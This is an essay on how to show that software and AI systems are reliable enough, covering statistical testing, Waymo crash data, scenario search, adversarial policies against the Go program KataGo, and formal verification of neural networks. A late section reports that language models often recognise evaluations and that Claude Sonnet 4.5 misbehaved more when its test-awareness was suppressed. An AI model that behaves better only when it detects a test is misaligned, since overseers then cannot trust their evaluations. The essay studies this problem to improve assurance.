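### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Developers usually have a long record of failures and repairs before the final version exists. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this record and extends it, so assessors can estimate the final version's failure rate without testing it from scratch. This is attractive because the testing of earlier versions would otherwise be wasted.

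Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of these rates fairly well. On that line, each repair cuts the failure rate by about three quarters.

The target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights at ten inputs a second, allows a failure on only 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the inputs. If the line continues to hold, the developers reach this after removing 23 bugs. The 23rd appears on only about one input in 10<sup>14</sup>, so waiting for it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, with one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than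 real time. The last bug in A1 would still take 42 years to appear.

Littlewood found similar diminishing returns in real projects. In one command-and-control system, about 6,400 seconds of testing brought the estimated average time between failures to 289 seconds. Getting it to 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long, took more than 74,000 seconds of testing. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. He also cites IBM figures showing that about a third of the faults in several large products would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. A product with 500 such faults would fail from one of them about once every ten years, almost always in a way nobody had seen before.

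Littlewood thinks the more serious objection is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault might be. A good record of earlier repairs is weak evidence that the last one introduced no fault. He concludes that the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change.

### What assessors knew before the test

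*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if assessors start with no knowledge of a system and see it run for t hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

This result follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After t failure-free hours, a rate of r has a weight proportional to e<sup>−rt</sup>, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For a ten-hour flight after 1,000 failure-free hours, it is 99%. For the chance of failure on that flight to be one in a billion, t must be about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method. The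 figure of one half depends on the initial assumption about failure rates. Another standard assumption gives 71%, which is little more reassuring for anyone who hopes to run a system far longer than they have tested it.

Developers know something about an aircraft or a driverless car before they test it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety makes this point and argues that assessors should ask how much test driving *adds* to what they could already claim. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, and these should count as evidence of safety.

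Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to take assessors' prior beliefs into account without overstating what they know. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can rarely supply honestly. In the conservative version, they state only one or two beliefs they can defend. They then consider every set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs and report the result for the least favourable one.

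Suppose the claim is that a system fails less than once in a million hours. After reviewing the design, the assessors are 90% sure that it fails at most once in ten million hours, but they don't specify how the other 10% is spread over higher failure rates. In the least favourable case, the system fails either once in ten million hours or slightly more than once in a million, because a system that barely violates the claim is the hardest to detect. After t failure-free hours, the odds in favour of the claim are then 9 × e<sup>0.0000009t</sup> to 1. The probability that the claim is true reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million hours under the 3/r rule, although the comparison is loose because the 3/r rule gives a confidence level rather than a probability. If the assessors were only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 3.3 million hours, which is no improvement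 on the 3/r rule.

The starting belief must also be about a lower failure rate than the one being claimed. If the claim is a rate below one failure in a million hours, and the assessors start out 90% sure only of that, no amount of failure-free testing will raise the conservative estimate of confidence above 90%. In the least favourable case, the true rate is either just below the limit or just above it, and testing cannot distinguish the two.

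So the method saves a great deal of testing if the initial 90% is sound, and the dispute is then about where that number came from. The mailing-list contributor, whose own group has done such calculations, concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Ariane 5's engineers would have thought it very likely that their alignment software would work, as it had on Ariane 4. Littlewood cites their rocket as a case of competent people getting such a judgement wrong, along with a study in which physicists were overconfident about their own measurements. He also cites the safety records of recent airliners as evidence that engineers sometimes judge correctly.

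At Sizewell B, experts combined the evidence informally. The original requirement allowed the protection software to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Before licensing, the assessors had results from extensive tests, a large computer analysis of the code and information about how the developers had worked, but the tests did not represent the demands that the software would meet in operation. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but no better. The station's designers then re-examined the wider safety case and found that this weaker figure was enough, so the requirement could be relaxed.

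In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and stood by its basic conclusion. But they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that assessors can collect and the money available for testing. They also disagreed with engineers who stopped asking for numbers because no one can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Those engineers still believe that some practices make systems safer than others, and it is hard to argue for that without saying how much safer.

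### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars are a good test case because human drivers provide a benchmark and companies have now driven a very long way. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated the mileage needed to support three kinds of safety claim. Its benchmarks were the American rates of 1.09 crash deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

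| Claim about the car | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no worse than the human one (95% confidence, no events during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance that the test detects it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

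The first row applies the 3/r rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover its 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion in the last row. The second row takes so long because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe enough through test driving alone before selling them.

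They also treated the human rate as fixed and known, which makes the figures optimistic. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers when testing began might not match them when it ended.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

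| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |

Waymo reports the first three comparisons as reductions of 95%, 82% and 82%, from which the approximate counts are calculated. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 13% of the human benchmark. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and excludes cases whose reports have not arrived. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

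The results for single cities are weaker than they look. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, meaning it had none. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the paper's main findings, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The newer figures use the same methods on nearly five times the distance. Waymo chose the benchmarks and did the calculations, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so outsiders can repeat the count.

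The miles therefore support the claim that, on the roads where they operate, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have been. This is a stronger result than most people in 2016 expected from driving alone. But the miles came from carrying passengers on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release, so the result does not refute them.

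At the national death rate, about three people would die over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's mileage is just short of the 275 million in the table, but that figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's comparison doesn't count deaths separately from serious injuries. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for these cars, since it includes motorcycles and every kind of road.

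Showing that the death rate is 20% lower than human drivers' would take far longer. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, which implies about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, the 11 billion miles needed would take about 55 years. A larger fleet or a much bigger difference in death rates would shorten this. The fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is evidence from a different kind of crash. A fault that is rare and nearly always fatal would barely affect the injury figures.

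The comparison also does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its software with an alert driver in other research, but it says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Three assumptions that can break

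All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood points out that engineers speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that they cannot calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose a car fails on average once in 1,000 hours of driving in snow and never in dry weather. In a city with snow for 1% of driving hours, it fails once in 100,000 hours. A test fleet that drives in snow only a tenth as often will measure a failure rate ten times too low, and a fleet in Phoenix may never record a failure.

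Waymo's record is hard to apply elsewhere because none of its current cities has much snow, its benchmark leaves out freeways, and, as Quartz reports, analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Within those limits, the sample is nearly ideal because the test is the service itself, but it would still contain few events that affect a whole city at once. If a power cut turns off every traffic light, a thousand cars may all make the same mistake that evening, however many miles they have driven between them. The formula requires miles to be independent, and miles driven during such an event are not.

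A test can also misrepresent real use if the system is able to tell the two apart and behaves differently.

The second assumption is that the software stays the same. Waymo assesses each release before putting it on the road, so its cars have driven their 271.3 million miles on a succession of software versions. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, the count restarts with each version. At the fleet's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, one month without a serious crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a new version was no worse than human drivers on that measure. The same claim about deaths would take 16 months without a death or a software change. Most people would count some of the old version's record towards a new one, which is reasonable if the change is small. It is hard to say what counts as small for a learned component, because retraining it on a few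 thousand new pictures can unintentionally alter its response to other pictures.

Finally, somebody or something has to notice each failure. If testers miss half of them, the true rate is twice what they measure. On the road, people rarely overlook an injury, so the count depends mostly on which crashes the definition includes. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police record human crashes. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two human-driven cars collided while avoiding it, the comparison would leave out that crash.

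The problem is harder in simulation. Fast, cheap computers have made very long test runs possible, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that judges each result can be trusted. Whoever writes that program has to decide what counts as a failure. Automated random testing therefore needs a description of harm, even though it does not need a list of causes. If a simulator counts only collisions, it will record a run as failure-free even when the car blocks an ambulance for five minutes, and ten million more such runs will not reveal the fault.

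## Searching for failures that nobody has listed

Random testing takes a long time because nearly all of it covers situations the system handles well. Suppose a driverless car fails once in a million hours of ordinary driving, always when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van into low sun. Testers who simulate only pedestrians, vans and low sun may see the failure in an afternoon.

Testers who search for failures give up knowing how often the car fails. If 40 of 1,000 hand-picked runs end in a collision, they can't infer a 4% failure rate on the road, because nobody knows how often such runs happen there. If none ends in a collision, the testers may have picked the wrong runs. Assessors should therefore keep the results of these searches separate from those of random testing.

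### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, organises this search. It covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says the standard attributes this behaviour to "functional insufficiencies", meaning incomplete requirements or technical limits, and to the "triggering conditions" that expose them. When the car brakes for a picture of a child on a bus, the insufficiency is that its software cannot tell a picture from a child, and the triggering condition is the bus.

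The standard sorts every scenario a car might meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: engineers have thought of it, and the car copes | Area 2: engineers have thought of it, and the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has thought of it, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has thought of it, and the car may cause harm |

Engineers try to shrink area 3. When testers discover a scenario there, it moves to area 2, and a successful redesign moves it to area 1.

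Shrinking area 3 may not make a car much safer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Removing a thousand scenarios that each occur once a century does less good than removing one that occurs every week. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that neither ISO 21448 nor its older companion, ISO 26262, defines "hazardous behaviour". An assessor who reads that area 3 is now acceptably small should ask what the developers counted as hazardous and how they estimated the number of hazardous scenarios they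 had not found.

### Simulating scenarios

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes scenario-based testing as a process that starts from a suspected insufficiency. Engineers write scenarios that might expose it, turn these into concrete test cases and decide what counts as a pass. For example, if they suspect that a car reacts late to people who appear suddenly, they might write a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, with a range for the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance between them. Testing every combination of 20 values for each takes 8,000 runs, which a simulator can finish overnight.

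Scenarios can also come from real crashes. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes of human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one driver or the other. In the 52 runs where the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, there was no collision. In the 39 runs where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

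This is good evidence about how people crash, but a driverless car can also fail in ways that people don't. Before the crash at Tempe, Uber's software discarded its record of a pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her, a fault that no archive of human crashes contains. A simulator can hide such a fault too. Many simulators give the driving software a correct list of the objects around the car, which saves the work of imitating cameras and radar. In such a simulator, Uber's software would have received a constant label, "pedestrian", and the fault would never have appeared.

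### Covering combinations

Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, low sun and roadworks, combine in 1,024 ways. If a failure depends on only three conditions, combinatorial testing can cover every possible trigger in 13 carefully chosen runs. There are 960 ways to choose three conditions and set each to yes or no, and each run covers 120 of them.

Combinatorial testing relies on failures depending on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined fault reports from several kinds of software. In a NASA database system, one condition was enough to cause 67% of the failures, two were enough for 93%, and three for 98%. No failure in the systems they studied needed more than six conditions.

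All of that software was written by hand, with rules like "if this and this, do that". A learned component that reads camera images may respond to thousands of pixels together, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on two or three conditions that an engineer can name. Adding random variation to combinatorial tests can partly make up for this. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which such tests of fault-diagnosis software revealed weak spots and unwanted sensitivity to particular settings.

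The simulator also limits this method. If simulated rain blurs the camera image but doesn't change the tyres' grip, testers will record the combination of rain and a steep hill as tested, even though the run didn't test how the vehicle handles a slippery slope.

### Steering the simulator towards a crash

In adaptive stress testing, an optimiser chooses the scenario. Testers run the system in a simulator and let the optimiser set the random elements, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users, at every step. The optimiser earns a reward when the system fails and loses some for choices that would be improbable in reality. Over thousands of runs, it learns to produce failures by the most probable route. If one route to a collision needs three gusts of wind, each with a chance of 1 in 100, and another needs a single gust with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the second is a hundred times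 more probable and scores higher.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method on a prototype system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The optimiser searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found more of them than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable.

A related method searches for failures and also estimates how often they would occur, which a search normally can't do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. They gave the resulting crashes less weight to compensate for how much more often each manoeuvre occurred than on real roads. They report that this method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000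 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

An optimiser is unusually good at finding mistakes in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians can pass through parked cars, it will soon produce a collision in which one walks out through a car door into the vehicle's path, and engineers may spend a week on a failure that cannot happen. They can catch such errors by repeating the worst cases on a test track. Simulator errors that hide real failures are harder to catch. If the simulator treats two sensor faults as independent when one cause produces both, the optimiser is penalised so heavily for combining them that it may never do so. And if the simulator's floors don't reflect, no optimiser would have found the parking robot's trouble with the polished floor.

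### A weak strategy that beats a superhuman program

The best evidence that a search can find failures that ordinary use misses comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these to look ahead at possible continuations. It plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

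Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internals. It learned only from its own moves and used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

The game ends when both players pass. The first attacker lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, and won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

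Once that weakness was fixed, they searched again and found another. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman once it examines more than 128 positions per move. When it examined 4,096, the attacker won 97% of games. When it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

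Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the recorded games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He won again after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a professional would almost never lose against anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

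KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Those years of use were in effect a very long random test, drawn from games between players who were trying to play well. The failure rate was close to zero in such games and 97% in games against the attacker. Each rate is correct for its own operational profile, and publishing the trick changed the profile. Harel and colleagues count people who deliberately probe for weaknesses as one reason an autonomous system's surroundings are hard to predict. Such probing matters less for an aircraft's brakes, which contend with weather, than for a car that pranksters can step in front of or a weapon that an enemy will try to deceive.

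### Closing the hole, repeatedly

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they changed the type of network, because KataGo's relied on local patterns and might have been missing the shape of the whole ring. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the board to each other directly. The table gives the results of both papers, with one figure from *Beyond the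 Board*, the second team's summary of its work.

| Network under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
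| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended network faced an attacker that had trained against it or a closely related network. The networks did well against attackers they had already faced. After its nine rounds, KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers and lost only to the ninth. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack is easy and that none of the defences withstood a newly trained one. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round network when the network examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

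They also found a different weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking them back. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when the network examined 512 positions per move. People can copy some of the newer attacks, though less easily. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows Pelrine beating the same network when it barely looked ahead, and notes that beating it when it looks further ahead requires precision that people find hard to learn.

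Results from 2025 are better, but the tests were less demanding. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, combined the two kinds of network and cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attacker from 70% to 24%. But that attacker was already known, and earlier defences had done even better against known attackers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo itself has since moved to transformers and now plays better and misreads less often. KataGo's vulnerability never came from weak play, so this is little reason to think the vulnerability has gone. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".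 Rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for anyone to include them all in the training data.

In the nine rounds, training the attackers to find weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Searches that need less computing would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that looks for many different situations in which a game-playing program does badly, without training an attacker.

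### Estimating what is still missing

No search can show that it has found every kind of failure, but a record of past failures gives some indication of how many remain. New kinds must be rare if nearly every failure on record is of a kind that has occurred many times, but there are probably more to come if many kinds have occurred only once.

The statistician I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 failures, and 12 of them are the only examples of their kind. If one failure is removed from the record at random, there is a 12/200, or 6%, chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind. The next failure is in much the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

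If the fleet has one failure per 1,000 hours, a new kind turns up about every 17,000 hours (1,000/0.06). One car driving ten hours a day would take more than four years to cover that time, while a thousand such cars would take less than two days. Even if engineers cured every kind of failure on record without causing new ones, the fleet would still fail about once in 17,000 hours. The 6% share is based on a count of only twelve, though, so the true share could easily be 3% or 10%.

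The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain. The missing 6% could be a single kind that appears about once in 17,000 hours, which one repair would remove. It could also be 10,000 kinds that each appear about once in 170 million hours, in which case one repair would barely reduce the failure rate. Statisticians call the second case a heavy tail. Driving probably has one, since familiar conditions combine in so many ways. A heavy tail doesn't invalidate the estimate for the next failure, but it does mean that new kinds will keep appearing for a long time.

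Changing surroundings are a worse problem, because the formula assumes that the next failure comes from the same conditions as the last 200. A record from before electric scooters existed contains no information about them. For the same reason, testers can't apply the formula to the results of an optimiser's search to predict what will happen on the road. At best, they learn how much more that search would find if it continued.

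People also have to agree on what a kind is. An analyst who separates "missed a pedestrian in rain" from "missed a pedestrian at dusk" will have more kinds that occurred once, perhaps 40 of the 200, and will report 20%. A colleague with broader categories might report 2%. The attacks on KataGo show why the choice matters. Human players see the rings in the various attacks as one trick, but the network learned to resist one ring and lost to the next. It is more useful to count two failures as one kind if a single repair fixes both, although engineers can only be sure of that after they have made the repair.

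### Systems that can tell a test from real use

All of this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn up the pollution controls during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

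Language models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that, given one test conversation and one real one, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In other measurements from 2025 and 2026, models remarked, unprompted, that they might be in a test in anywhere from a few per cent of test runs to more than half, depending on the model and the test. Newer models tend to do this more often. These counts can miss many cases, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

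Suppose a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure. By the 3/r rule, that supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses. If the model recognised 80% of the tests and behaves better when it does, only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a claim of less than one failure in 200. Even that bound may be too low, because the tests the model mistakes for real use are likely to be ordinary ones, while staged emergencies tend to look artificial. Using an optimiser to find failures makes this worse, because it searches for strange situations.

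A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, so researchers have to check whether recognition changes its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Testers can make recognition harder by building tests from recordings of real use, but these recordings contain few of the rare situations that testers are looking for.

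## Proving that a system meets its specification

In formal verification, engineers write down a model of the system, a property and a set of inputs, and prove mathematically that the model has the property for every input in the set. The set can include inputs nobody has thought of. It can also include both inputs that look like tests and inputs that don't, so a system can't pass by recognising tests and behaving well only in them. If the real inputs stay within the set and the real system behaves like the model, the proof supports a claim of no failures at all, whereas random tests can show at best that failures are rare.

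### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose two sensors on a robot arm send readings x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and a tiny neural network turns them into the arm's speed, y, in metres per second:

- h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)
- h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1)
- y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

The network has two internal units, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input unchanged (the unit is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is "off"). The engineers want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

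The method that needs the least computation is to work out the range of each quantity separately. Both x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to settle whether y can exceed 1.5. The method overestimates y because it assumes both units can reach 1 together, but h<sub>1</sub> reaches 1 only when x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, and then h<sub>2</sub> is 0.

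The engineers get a better answer by considering each combination of on and off separately, because the network is a linear formula within each one.

| h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Formula for y | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> | 1 |
| Off | On | x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2x<sub>1</sub> − 1 | 1 |

So y never exceeds 1, which proves the property with some margin. The four short calculations cover infinitely many pairs of readings, and they don't require anyone to foresee what might cause a particular pair, such as 0.83 and 0.12.

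Now suppose the first sensor develops a fault and sends x<sub>1</sub> = 1.3 while x<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. Both units are on, each equal to 0.8, and the arm moves at 1.6 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it covers only readings between 0 and 1. The engineers could have proven the same property for values of x<sub>1</sub> up to 1.25. Beyond that it is false, so they would need another way to keep such readings out. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) recommends that an assurance argument state what it does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to changes in its surroundings.

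### From aircraft advice to photographs

Two units have four on/off combinations, and 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of proof practical for networks that people might actually use. Its 45 networks had 300 units each and came from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. They were designed to replace a table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

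One property required that the collision-avoidance network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex treated each property as a set of linear inequalities and split a unit into its on and off cases only when it had to, so it never examined most of the combinations. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The same questions are now an easy test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks. Three tools answered all of them, finding 139 properties true and 47 false, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed only about two seconds. When a tool finds a property false, it produces a counterexample, an input on which the network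 violates the property, which can be as useful to engineers as a proof.

Most of the leading tools combine the two methods from the small example. They compute rough bounds for a whole set of inputs, split the set or a unit where the bounds are too loose, and discard each piece once they prove the property for it. The table shows what the best tool achieved on some of the 2026 problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions answered |
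|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states | 12 of 12 (6 true, 6 false) |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule over a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 (139 true, 47 false) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 36 of 45 (all false) |
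| Objects seen by an indoor robot | 0.5–7.4 million | Label stays the same when the camera moves slightly | 99 of 100 (93 true, 6 false) |
| General photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 (all true) |

The parameter counts overstate the progress, because the properties proved become narrower as the networks grow. Proofs about the small networks in the first two rows cover a wide range of situations, while proofs about the others cover only very small changes to a single picture. The indoor robot's camera, for example, moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An assessor cannot use a proof about one picture of a chair to draw conclusions about another chair, or about the same chair seen from the other side of the room.

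The difficulty lies in the specification, so faster computers would not remove it. Nobody can define mathematically which images contain a stop sign. Researchers therefore start with an image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label when the image changes slightly. No tool proved that the traffic-sign networks met even this modest requirement for any of the 45 questions.

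VGG-16 also dates from 2014. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was already the largest network in the previous year's competition. Qwen3-235B, the language model that gave 80 different accounts of Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGG-16. The competition includes two image networks built, like language models, from transformers, but their proposers deliberately kept each below 80,000 parameters.

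Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Kaulen trained such networks on a standard collection of small photographs. One network labelled 84% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of the checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

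### What two famous theorems imply

Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for problems of this kind, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the worst case, each additional unit may double the work.

The theorem applies to the whole class of networks and does not determine whether any particular network is hard to verify. It therefore doesn't show that large networks cannot be verified, though people sometimes conclude this. The theorem held in 2017, when some of the ACAS Xu questions took days to answer, and it still holds now that they take seconds.

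For example, one set of problems in the competition consisted of 100 random logic puzzles of a classic NP-complete type, each encoded as a ReLU network. The largest puzzles have 100 yes-or-no variables and so 2<sup>100</sup> possible solutions, as many as the input combinations of the controller with 100 on/off inputs, which no laboratory could test exhaustively. Four tools each solved every puzzle within the limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. Random puzzles are easier than the hardest ones of the same size, but a network trained to fly an aircraft isn't a worst case either.

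The theorem is still a reason not to assume that the next network will be as easy to verify as the last. Another set of problems uses a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it does, so a developer who wants a proof should plan for one from the start.

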